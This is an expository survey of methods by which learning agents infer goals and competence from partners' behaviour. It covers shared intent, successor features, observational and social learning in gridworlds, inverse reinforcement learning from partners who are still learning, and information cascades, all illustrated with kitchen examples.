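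Two computer models played the same game. In the *reward-sharing* model, MADDPG, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, trained all three hunters on the same reward. In the *Imagined We* model, each hunter acts as though a single mind, "We", controlled all three, and uses Bayes' rule to infer from their combined action which stag "We" is after. At each step, the hunter picks a stag at random, weighted by its current beliefs, plans how all three should chase it, and carries out its own part of the plan. It then updates its beliefs based on what all three did.

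In the model, the hunters are assumed to have a common goal, and they infer only which one it is, as the helper does. The difference is that the diners had ordered a particular dish before anyone started cooking, whereas no stag is the right one until the hunters settle on it. A hunter can therefore count its own movement as evidence of what the team is doing, while the helper's own trip to the cheese drawer is not evidence of what the diners ordered.

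With one stag, the two models are identical because the Imagined We hunters use the reward-sharing policy to plan each chase. As the number of stags grew, the reward-sharing team's score fell at each step, even though Tang and colleagues had trained it separately for each number of stags. The Imagined We team's score stayed about the same, and the human teams scored more with four stags than with one or two. A later study from the same project, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, put people and models on the same teams. Teams that mixed humans with Imagined We hunters performed like all-human teams, while adding more reward-sharing hunters made performance worse.

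These results show that agents with a common payoff can still fail to agree on what to do, but they are weaker evidence that such agents fail because they lack commitment in Gilbert's sense. Imagined We hunters have no obligations and cannot rebuke one another. They only infer a common target, and that inference alone may explain their coordination. The reward-sharing team's failure may also be due more to its training than to the common payoff, since a team that had fully learned to maximise the shared reward would presumably have coordinated its chases as well. With four stags, the reward-sharing team's touches were *more* concentrated on particular stags than those of the other two teams, so spreading its catches across too many targets does not fully explain its low score.

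Still, the game shows that when several goals are equally good, a partner's movements are evidence of which one he is pursuing now. The learner needs some other reason to expect him to be chasing the same stag a minute later.

### Learning from a partner who wants something slightly different

Most partners want neither exactly what the learner wants nor something unrelated. Two drivers on the same motorway both want to arrive without crashing, but one prefers to go faster and the other likes to leave more space. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, give a method for learning from other agents in this situation. They write the reward as

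$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w} = \sum_i \phi_i(s,a)\, w_i .$$

The *features* $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ measure what happens at each step and are the same for everyone. The *preference vector* $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weight a particular agent gives to each feature. In the kitchen, the features might be plates served and cleanliness, and a cook in a hurry would put more weight on plates served.

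The method also uses *successor features*, the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ can expect to accumulate:

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\psi}^\pi(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}.$$

The successor features describe what a policy leads to, and the preference vector specifies how much someone would like the result. A learner who knows the successor features of her colleague's policy can therefore score that policy by *her own* preferences.

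Suppose a fast colleague's way of working has successor features of (8, 2) for plates and cleanliness, and a tidy colleague's has (4, 7). A helper with preferences (0.6, 0.8) scores the fast colleague at $0.6 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 2 = 6.4$ and the tidy one at 8.0, so she does what the tidy one would do. With preferences (0.8, 0.6), the scores would be 7.6 and 7.4, and she would follow the fast one.

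The general rule is to take the action

$$\arg\max_a \max_k \boldsymbol{\psi}^k(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}',$$

where $\mathbf{w}'$ is the learner's preference vector and $k$ runs over the observed agents and the learner itself. The learner applies the rule afresh in every state, so she can borrow from the fast colleague at the stove and from the tidy one at the sink. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for her as any one of the policies she borrows from. In practice they are estimates, and a policy that looks best may only be the one she has overestimated most. Filos and colleagues therefore keep two estimates of each agent's successor features and act on the more pessimistic score.

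This rule does not include the partner's preferences. The learner only has to see that the partner's action in this state would get her more of what she wants than her own policy would, even if he wants something different.

### Recovering features from behaviour

The learner sees only states, actions and which agent took each action. Filos and colleagues recover the rest, including the features and successor features, with a procedure they call *inverse temporal difference learning*, which alternates between two steps.

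In one step, the learner adjusts each agent's successor features and preferences so that they explain its actions. The assumed model is

$$P(a \mid s, k) = \frac{\exp\left(\boldsymbol{\psi}^k(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}^k\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\boldsymbol{\psi}^k(s,a')^\top \mathbf{w}^k\right)},$$

which is the noisily rational partner again. There is no separate $\beta$, because a longer $\mathbf{w}^k$ has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. The loss for this step is the behavioural cloning loss.

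In the other step, the learner works out what each moment must have contributed for the totals to be consistent:

$$\boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a) \approx \boldsymbol{\psi}^k(s,a) - \gamma\, \boldsymbol{\psi}^k(s',a').$$

Ordinary temporal difference learning estimates long-run totals from the rewards at each step, whereas this procedure works out the reward at each step from the totals. If a colleague's behaviour implies a total of 10 for plates from this step and 9 from the next, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then this step contributed $10 - 0.9 \times 9 = 1.9$. The same features have to fit every agent, so they can't just encode one agent's preferences.

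Filos and colleagues prove that when both steps fit perfectly, $\boldsymbol{\phi}^\top \mathbf{w}^k$ equals agent $k$'s true reward up to a scaling factor and potential shaping. The helper could already tolerate both ambiguities. To test the procedure on its own, they trained new agents on the rewards it had inferred from expert demonstrations. In a simulated roundabout, the new agents earned 92% as much as agents trained on the true rewards. They earned 77% in CoinGrid, a small grid with coloured coins, and only 35% in FruitBot, a more complex video game played from the raw image.

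The learner finds its *own* preferences by fitting $\boldsymbol{\phi}^\top \mathbf{w}'$ to the rewards it receives. The helper receives no rewards, so she has no way to estimate $\mathbf{w}'$, and the natural choice is to use her colleague's $\mathbf{w}^k$ instead. This is the shared-intent assumption, which in this framework substitutes for the missing rewards.

A learner that already knows which features matter can learn a new goal from very little reward. In CoinGrid, Filos and colleagues showed their learner other agents that collected either red or green coins, then moved it to four new tasks in which each colour could be worth collecting or avoiding. Before receiving any reward on the new task, it got the maximum score of 1 only when both colours were worth collecting, and scored 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 on the other three tasks. After one episode it scored 1 on all four. An imitation method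 called SQIL had not improved after one episode, although it reached the same score after a hundred. Watching the others had taught the learner that colours mattered, so it only had to learn whether to collect or avoid each one.

### How close the preferences have to be

Filos and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a learner can lose by borrowing policies. Let $Q^*$ be the value of the best possible policy for the learner's preferences $\mathbf{w}'$, and $Q^\pi$ the value of the policy it gets by borrowing. Then for every state and action,

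$$Q^* - Q^\pi \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert \mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + 2\delta_r + \lVert \mathbf{w}'\rVert\,\delta_\psi + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector, and $\min_j \lVert \mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert$ is the distance from the learner's preferences to those of the nearest demonstrator. The other terms cover estimation errors, where $\delta_r$ is the largest error in the rewards at any step and $\delta_\psi$ is the error in the successor features.

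With no errors, only the distance matters. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and the learner's preference vector has length 1, the learner can earn at most 1 per step, or 10 in total after discounting.

| Distance to the nearest demonstrator | Loss the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |

For preference vectors of length 1, the bound allows a loss of up to twice the distance between them, as a fraction of the best return. This fraction doesn't depend on $\gamma$, because a longer horizon raises the possible loss and the best return by the same factor. At a distance of 0.5, the bound allows a loss as large as the best return, so it no longer guarantees the learner any return, even though the vectors are only about 29 degrees apart. The 0.28 in the table is the distance between preferences of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which belong to two cooks who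 would probably say they wanted the same thing.

Errors in the learned rewards can cause a larger loss than differences in preferences. With the same $\gamma$, a reward error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of $20 \times (0.02 + 0.1) = 2.4$, more than a preference distance of 0.1 allows. The error accumulates over all future steps, and the learner may then choose a policy because of it.

This is a worst-case bound, so actual losses may be far smaller. In the restaurant, two cooks with rather different preferences might still follow the same recipe, and borrowing would then cause no loss. The bound depends only on the nearest demonstrator, so watching someone with very different tastes does not weaken it as long as the estimates stay accurate. However, the bound assumes that each demonstrator behaves optimally for its own preferences, while the inference step assumes that demonstrators are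 noisily rational, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the agents that the method is built to learn from.

### Driving among other cars

Filos and colleagues tested the method in Highway, a driving simulator in which the learner has to reach its goal without hitting other cars. At every step, the learner sees the states and actions of the five nearest cars, which follow scripts, but not their rewards or goals. They compared the method with two imitation methods, behavioural cloning and SQIL, and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only the learner's own rewards. A fourth method added a cloning loss to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each learning curve averages three runs, too few to say much about small differences.

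When the other cars had the same objective as the learner, the imitation methods learned fastest. Each car was driving for itself, so the goals were parallel, and the right action for the learner was to do what the others did. An imitator whose partners share its goal has less to learn because it never has to find out its own preferences. PsiPhi-learning was competitive and beat reinforcement learning with the added cloning loss, while ordinary reinforcement learning was slow.

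In another version, which Filos and colleagues call "adversarial", the other cars did not move, and the learner had to speed up and reach a particular lane while steering around them. Imitation did very badly, which is unsurprising because its only examples were stationary cars. PsiPhi-learning kept up with ordinary reinforcement learning because its borrowing rule lets the learner fall back on its own policy when no observed policy scores well on its preferences.

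These cars were unhelpful, but they didn't respond to the learner or try to mislead it, and Filos and colleagues say that they did not study strategic settings. A rival who knew the learner was watching might make a bad policy look good, and the experiment does not test for that.

The third version had mixed goals, with the other cars differing from the learner in target speed, preferred lane and following distance. PsiPhi-learning clearly beat every other method here. Filos and colleagues regard this version as the most realistic. It is also the one where the shared-intent assumption is partly true, so a learner does badly if it accepts the assumption completely or ignores the other drivers. PsiPhi-learning also did best in FruitBot, where the learner watched one agent collect everything, another avoid the fruit, and a third act at random.

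The bound does not explain the Highway results, because Filos and colleagues used a discount factor of 1 there, which makes $2/(1-\gamma)$ infinite. The support for the method there comes from the three runs.

A learner's own experience also helped it predict what others would do. In the roundabout, Filos and colleagues measured how well different learners predicted other drivers' actions on data they had not trained on. Behavioural cloning and inverse temporal difference learning alone each got a little over 80% right. A learner that also drove and earned rewards on several tasks reached about 95%, because its own experience improved the features it used to model the other drivers.

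### When the partners respond to each other

PsiPhi-learning treats the other agents as part of the environment, which can lead a learner astray when they are anticipating one another. A cook who doesn't pick up the frying pan may dislike frying, or may expect his colleague to do it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, extend inverse temporal difference learning to cover this. They replace agent $i$'s successor features with an average over what it expects the others to do:

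$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\psi}}_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \mu_i(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\boldsymbol{\psi}_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right],$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions and $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s belief about them. If the cook was almost certain that his colleague would take the pan, leaving it says little about his tastes. Zhang and colleagues do not observe these beliefs. They assume that each agent's expectations match how the others actually behaved in the recordings, so an agent that misjudged its partner could mislead the method.

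The extension also handles continuous actions, such as moving any distance in any direction. With infinitely many possible actions, the sum in the noisily rational model becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues train the model to score the recorded action above a sample of alternatives.

The method extends only the inference. It takes a fixed set of recordings and returns a reward function for each agent, but no learner then borrows policies. Whether borrowing would work among partners who adapt to each other remains open. A policy that worked well when everyone expected the fast colleague to follow it may work less well when the helper follows it.

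Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated games with three training runs each. In Simple Spread, two agents share a reward for covering two landmarks between them. The method gave each agent its own preference vector, without assuming that their rewards matched, and recovered nearly identical rewards for both. With discrete actions, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.94.

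The other games were harder. In Gems, each agent can collect its own gem for a reward of 1 or cooperate to collect a purple one for 6, and the correlation was 0.71. In Simple Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark while the other tries to block it. The correlation was 0.85 for the agent trying to reach the landmark but only 0.56 for the blocker. On this measure, the method beat both earlier methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with in all three games. With continuous actions, the blocker's correlation fell to 0.34, and a policy based on the method's results played that role much worse than the expert.

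They also applied the method to recordings of five pairs of mice in an experiment where both animals had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The rewards inferred for leaders depended mainly on where the leader was, while those inferred for followers rose steeply when the two animals were close together. An observer who watched only a follower and took its behaviour as a demonstration of the task would learn to stay near the other mouse and might never learn which zones gave rewards.

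A mouse that wanted only the reward would also stay close to its partner if it had found that its partner knew the way, so the result does not show that followers enjoy company more than leaders do. Zhang and colleagues limited the possible rewards to those based on the animals' positions and the distance between them, and they claim only that the rewards they found are compatible with the behaviour. Even if both mice had the same goal, the follower's trajectory could point the learner to the follower's partner instead of to the reward.

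## Whether the partner knows the task and does it well

A partner can share the learner's goal, as the follower mouse may have done, and still not be worth watching. The second premise, that the partner knows the task and does it well, covers three things.

A partner may know the goal (such as what the table ordered), know facts the learner lacks (such as where the bread is), and be skilled, meaning that it reliably does what its goal calls for. People often have one of these without the others. A trainee who has read the order ticket knows the goal but may burn the onions. A porter who has stocked the cupboards for years knows where everything is but can't cook and hasn't seen the ticket. A visiting chef can cook but has to ask what the table ordered and where the pans are.

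A partner's lack of skill slows the helper down, while his ignorance of the goal limits how sure she can ever be. Suppose soup and salad are equally likely, and the helper thinks there is an 80% chance that her colleague read the ticket. If he didn't, he picked one of the two dishes at random. After watching him for a while she is certain that he is making soup. The probability that the table ordered soup is then

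$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9,$$

and watching him slice more onions will not raise it. In the earlier formula, this 0.9 is $P(\theta_L \mid \theta_P)$, which the shared-intent assumption had set to 1. The colleague does want to serve the table what it ordered, but he may be wrong about what that is. If he had certainly read the ticket but was clumsy, she could get as close to certainty as she liked by watching for longer. The number $\beta$ measures competence only in this second sense, and no value of it describes a man who expertly cooks the wrong dish.

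### A partner who knows where the goal is

*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) tested what a learner gains from a partner that knows the goal. The learner moved around a grid of two rooms, with a reward in one of the eight corners. A scripted "teacher" in the same grid always knew which corner held the reward and walked there. The learner earned a reward only by reaching the goal itself. Its training neither identified the teacher as an agent nor encouraged the learner to follow it.

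Borsa and colleagues found that the learner did equally well with and without the teacher when it could see the goal. When they hid the goal, the learner with a teacher eventually did much better. A learner that checks the corners one at a time visits 4.5 of them on average before it finds the right one. If the teacher's path shows only which room to search, the average falls to 2.5. The advantage held in larger layouts, and in the largest of them a learner on its own sometimes failed to find the goal.

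The teacher also helped when the learner could see only the area around itself. With a teacher, the learner did as well as or slightly better than a lone learner that could see the goal whenever it came into view, because the teacher's path revealed goals that were still out of sight.

In theory, a teacher that follows a fixed policy and never gets in the way cannot lower the learner's best possible score, because the learner can always ignore it. But the learner may come to depend on the teacher. Borsa and colleagues found that their trained learner stayed close to the teacher and followed it to the goal. This worked even in a new layout with nine rooms, but without the teacher the learner mostly waited in its starting room. They fixed this by hiding the teacher at random during training, at first 25% of the time and eventually all of the time, until the learner could reach the goal alone.

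These results suggest that a partner is useful only if it has hidden information, and *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) summarises them that way. An experiment added in the published version of Borsa, Heess and colleagues' paper (2019) is an exception. It had two identical-looking fruits, one worth +1 and the other −0.1, and the teacher knew no more than the learner and had to guess. After eating a fruit, the teacher briefly changed colour to show whether the fruit was good or bad. A learner with memory came to wait for the teacher to try one and then went straight to the good fruit, so it was learning from the result of the teacher's choice rather than from the choice itself.

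### Skilled partners in Goal Cycle

Ndousse and colleagues asked whether a learner can benefit from partners that start with no privileged information and are only better at the task. In the basic version of their gridworld, Goal Cycle, three identical-looking tiles appear in random places on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent earns +1 for the first tile it reaches and +1 for each further tile it visits in a hidden correct order, and loses 1.5 for visiting a tile out of order. The agents' goals are parallel, since each collects its own rewards.

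With three tiles there are only two possible orders. After the first tile, a blind guess has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$. The guess reveals the order, so an agent that has already learned to use this information can earn +1 for every later tile and soon make up for the expected loss. An agent that hasn't learned this does better by stopping after one tile. Ndousse and colleagues trained experts with a small penalty first and then raised it.

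The agents' colours showed how well they were doing. Each agent had a score

$$c_t = 0.99\,c_{t-1} + r_t,$$

which went back to zero whenever it incurred a penalty. As the score rose, the agent's colour shifted from red towards blue. Old successes faded, so a reward counted for about a third as much after a hundred steps. A learner could therefore see which of its partners had recently been successful.

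Even so, an ordinary reinforcement learner has difficulty learning from what it sees. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler task, in which an agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach a reward. Suppose an expert opens the door in front of a learner that has never reached the reward. A standard policy-gradient method changes the learner's policy in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

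where $R_t$ is the total reward the learner receives after step $t$. If the learner earns nothing in that episode, every $R_t$ is zero and so is the whole sum. The learner has seen exactly what it needs to do, and its policy doesn't change at all. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, runs into a similar problem. After enough episodes without reward, all its estimates are close to zero, and it can give the right answer for the open door, zero again, without registering that the door is open.

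Goal Cycle is slightly different because the learner earns +1 for its first tile, so its gradient isn't exactly zero. But it earns that reward whichever tile it picks, even if it ignores the experts.

To fix this, Ndousse and colleagues gave the learner a second task, which was to predict what it would see next. They added the loss

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rvert,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next image and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the learner's prediction of it. The policy and the prediction share most of the same neural network. To predict an image in which an expert is crossing the grid, the network has to represent the expert and where it is heading, and it gets a training signal from every step, rewarded or not. The learner has no incentive to copy. If following another agent earns it little, it can learn to stop following.

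Ndousse and colleagues ran each method five times. Agents training alone never got a return above 1, even with the prediction loss. Neither did agents that used plain PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, while training beside two experts. With both the experts and the prediction loss, the learner ended up beating the experts in most runs. It also beat behavioural clones, which had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. The remaining runs failed completely, and five runs give only a rough idea of how often the method works.

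It is less clear that prediction is essential, because a variant that only had to reconstruct the *current* image also helped, though less. Part of the benefit may come from having the network represent the experts at all.

The learners beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties, then following once the order was clear. By then the expert knew something the learner did not, although both had started the episode equally ignorant. This makes the result closer to the hidden-goal experiments than it first appears, since the experts' skill was in finding out the hidden fact. The strategy depends on the goals being parallel, because in a common-payoff game the learner would share the expert's penalties and gain nothing by leaving the guessing to the expert.

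When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, the agents did not learn to rely on the experts. Without the penalty, a blind guess is worth +0.5, so an agent has little reason to wait for another to go first.

Learners trained beside imperfect experts still did better than agents trained alone, but only one run in five ended above the experts. An agent that is expert at one task can also do badly at a similar one. When Ndousse and colleagues put the three-tile experts in a version with four tiles, which has six possible orders, the experts repeatedly went to the wrong tiles and got large negative scores. Learners that had practised watching others did better than the three-tile experts when they could watch new experts at the four-tile version. These learners also coped in a maze where two agents moved at random alongside the experts.

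As in the earlier work, the learners could become dependent. In one run that Ndousse and colleagues followed in detail, the learner could at first solve the task both with experts and alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to rely on the experts and its solo performance fell. They went back to that point and continued training with 75% solo episodes and 25% beside experts. The learner then kept both abilities, and when alone it outperformed agents that had trained only alone. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) uses a similar test in simulations of agents searching for rewards. Its learners follow simple cues from a highly trained expert, without inferring the expert's goals, and are then tested without the expert.

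A more recent experiment gives reason to doubt that the benefits extend to richer environments. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) placed new agents beside trained experts in a larger world. The experts averaged 15.8 achievements per episode. Learners that could watch them averaged 14.4, or 15.4 with an extra loss modelled on that of Ndousse and colleagues, and neither group did discernibly better than learners that could not see an expert. This is consistent with the Goal Cycle results, because agents in the larger world got almost as far alone as the experts had, whereas a lone agent in Goal Cycle got stuck after one tile.

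### Partners who are still improving

A partner that is still learning the task does it badly at first, but the way its behaviour changes can reveal what it is trying to do. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) infer the reward from those changes. They assume that the partner is improving in a particular way, rather than that it is already competent. The "learner" in their title is the partner, whereas this report uses the word for the agent watching it.

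Suppose the partner currently follows policy $\pi_1$. Its next policy is

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how varied its behaviour remains. This looks like the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, except that $Q^{\pi_1}$ is what an action would earn if the partner carried on as it does *now*, with all its present faults, instead of acting optimally from then on. It also includes a bonus for varied behaviour.

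The difference matters for a trainee who burns three loaves out of four. A good loaf is worth 4 to him, a burnt one is worth nothing, and a plate of pasta, which he never spoils, is worth 2. Baking is worth only 1 to him on average, so he chooses pasta more often than baking. A helper who assumes that he would bake perfectly concludes that he values bread less than pasta. A helper who knows how often he burns bread, and that pasta is worth 2 to him, can work out the value of a good loaf. With $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the bonus and discounting, his choices show that baking is worth 1 less than pasta, which makes it worth 1. Since he succeeds one time in four and a burnt loaf is worth nothing, a good loaf must be worth 4.

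Jacq and colleagues prove that two consecutive policies are enough to recover a reward function:

$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right].$$

The first term is high for actions that the partner favours after improving. The second term measures how much the partner changes its behaviour in the state the action leads to. A large change means that the partner's old behaviour there was poor, which made the action look worse than it was. The second term corrects for this. The result equals the true reward up to the harmless ambiguity of potential shaping.

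In a small gridworld, the partner scored −19.7 when it acted at random at first, and 0.72 after one improvement to its policy. Neither policy did the task well, but from the two policies and knowledge of how the gridworld behaved, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

A real learner sees its partner's actions rather than the partner's exact policies, so Jacq and colleagues next gave their learner 1,000 state-action pairs from each stage of the partner's training. They also tried partners that improved in ways the method did not assume.

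| How the partner improved | Partner's best score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The learner beat its partner in three of four cases. In the fourth, with Q-learning, its average score was lower than its partner's, but the difference was smaller than the variation in the scores.

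The method also worked for three of four simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the performance of the partner's first observed policy and 1 is that of its last, the learner scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on these three. However, Jacq and colleagues had stopped observing the partner before it reached its best performance, and the learner started from a copy of the partner's last observed policy and then trained further. The scores show that training on the inferred reward improved performance, but they don't show that watching is better than practising. On the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, the learner scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the partner fell over so often early in training that the method inferred that lying on the ground was a goal.

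People learning a task often get worse before they get better, which breaks the assumption of steady improvement. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the partner adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to increase its reward, even if a particular step turns out badly. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and look for the weights $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ that minimise

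$$\sum_t \left\lVert \Delta_t - \alpha_t \nabla_\theta \boldsymbol{\psi}_t\, \boldsymbol{\omega} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far the partner's policy parameters moved at step $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ describes how small changes to the policy would have changed the total of each feature. If a trainee keeps changing his habits in ways that make service faster and the kitchen dirtier, the method gives speed a large weight. In a gridworld, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the rewards of all four kinds of partner they tried, including one on which the method of Jacq and colleagues failed. They also succeeded with the hopper. Once the partner has fully learned the task, its policy stops changing, so this approach has no more changes to learn from.

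*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network for the reward, so it doesn't need known features. It assumes instead that the partner's learning rate is known and small. To estimate the partner's policy at each stage, the method pools several consecutive trajectories and fits one policy to them by behavioural cloning. Pooling more trajectories gives more data but also mixes older behaviour with newer, so one term in the error bound shrinks as more are pooled while others grow. A helper would face the same choice when deciding whether to judge a trainee on tonight's work or the whole week's.

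Mistakes can reveal rewards that perfect behaviour would hide, as they did with the noisily rational cook. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study this in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* using *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown average payouts. An expert plays only the best machine, but a player that is still exploring also tries the others and gives up soonest on the worst. With the common upper-confidence methods, the number of times the player tries an inferior machine is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its shortfall, the gap between its average payout and the best machine's. An inferior machine tried four times as often as another therefore has about half the shortfall. Guo and colleagues prove that the payouts can be estimated consistently from such a player, and that the accuracy depends on how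 much it explores.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer sees only which machines its partner chooses, without the payouts or the exact method of choosing. Without further information, the observer can learn only what the partner believes about the rewards, and bad luck may have biased those beliefs. The paper argues that a second agent can still use them to build a better policy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider more general environments. They model the partner either as an agent whose average regret shrinks to zero or as one that gradually becomes noisily rational. For each kind of partner, they give guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

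All of these methods relax the requirement that the partner does the task well, but the partner must still be learning from the right reward. If a trainee misreads the order ticket and gets better at making soup, a learner who infers the goal from his improvement will wrongly infer that it is soup. A partner may also change only because it copies others, as language models sometimes do with their peers, and then its changes need not indicate any reward.

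### What can stand in for visible success

The environment in Goal Cycle computed the colours from the agents' actual rewards, which made competence easy to judge. Ndousse and colleagues modelled the colours on *prestige bias*, people's tendency to learn from those they perceive as successful or competent. They left open how a learner could predict a partner's performance without such a cue.

The helper can't see her colleague's reward, but she may see its effects, such as whether plates come back uneaten. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he reads every ticket and a 20% chance that he reads none and guesses between soup and salad. A guesser would serve three tables in a row correctly only one time in eight. So if he served the last three tables the right dish, the odds that he reads the tickets rise from 4:1 to 32:1, or about 97%. Watching him can now make her at most 98% sure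 of the current order, up from 90%.

If she sees no results, she needs different evidence for each kind of competence. Seeing him read the ticket is evidence that he knows the goal, even if he then cooks badly. If he goes straight to the right cupboard, he probably knows the kitchen. She can judge his skill by watching him make a dish she already knows. Smooth, confident work on the current dish is only weak evidence that he read the ticket correctly.

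The helper might also be able to say how bad her partner could be at the task, even if she doesn't know his actual skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. For each demonstrator, it keeps every reward function under which the observed behaviour is within $\epsilon$ of optimal. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can recover the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. One of these doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrations cover enough of the task. The limit has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Setting it too low may rule out the true reward, while setting it too high leaves so many possible rewards that the helper learns little from watching.

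## When neither partner knows the task and each learns from the other

The partners described so far, including those still improving through practice, had something of their own to teach the learner. Now suppose nobody in the kitchen has read the ticket, and the helper and her colleague each watch the other to find out what to cook. Whether either can learn anything depends on the third premise, that the partner's actions carry information the learner did not supply.

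### How one clue turns into near certainty

The helper has half-heard a waiter say what might have been "soup". Starting from even odds, this makes her 70% sure. Her colleague has heard nothing, but he sees her fetch the soup pot, adopts her view and starts slicing onions. She takes his slicing for a second clue, as good as hers and independent of it, and multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{49}{9},$$

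which is 84%. She now works with more conviction, and he becomes as sure as she is. If she treats his new confidence as fresh evidence too, the odds become $\frac{49}{9}\times\frac{49}{9}\approx 30$, or 97%. Another round would take her to 99.9%. This is *double counting*. The only evidence either of them has is still one half-heard word, and on 30% of nights like this the table ordered salad.

Her mistake is in how she models her colleague. Since he was copying her, he would have sliced onions whatever the table had ordered, so she should stay at 70%. The noisily rational model can't produce this result because it assumes that the partner knows the goal and acts on it, when in fact he based his action on the pot in her hand.

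### Correct reasoners can stop learning too

A group that avoids double counting may still settle on the wrong dish. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which people who reason correctly can still get stuck on a wrong choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work and explains it with a simple model that fits the kitchen example well.

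Suppose cooks arrive one at a time. Each has heard a clue about whether the order is soup or salad, and the clue is right 70% of the time. Each can see what the earlier cooks are making but not what they heard. The first cook makes what she heard, so the second can work out her clue from her choice. If his own clue disagrees, the two cancel out, and in the model he follows his own. So if the first two cooks both make soup, both must have heard "soup". The third cook then has two clues for soup and at most one for salad, so she makes soup whatever she heard. Her choice reveals nothing about her own clue, which leaves the fourth cook, and every later cook, in the same position as the third. This is an *information cascade*, in which people find it best to ignore what they privately know.

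The hundredth cook is therefore still relying on two clues and should be only 84% sure. In the other 16% of cases, everyone makes the wrong dish, although a large group would almost certainly identify the right one if the cooks could see each other's clues instead of only each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when each clue is barely better than a coin toss, fewer than four people on average act on their own information before a cascade begins.

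A cascade is easy to break because nobody in it is very sure. If a waiter gave all the cooks another garbled clue, this time for salad, their shared belief in soup would fall to 70%. The next cook who had privately heard "salad" would then think soup and salad equally likely and would follow his own clue. Later analyses of some human experiments found that mistaken cascades tended to correct themselves, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes.

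### Naive herding

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who make the helper's mistake of assuming that everyone before them acted only on a private clue. If a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant, these people count a hundred clues in its favour when they should count two.

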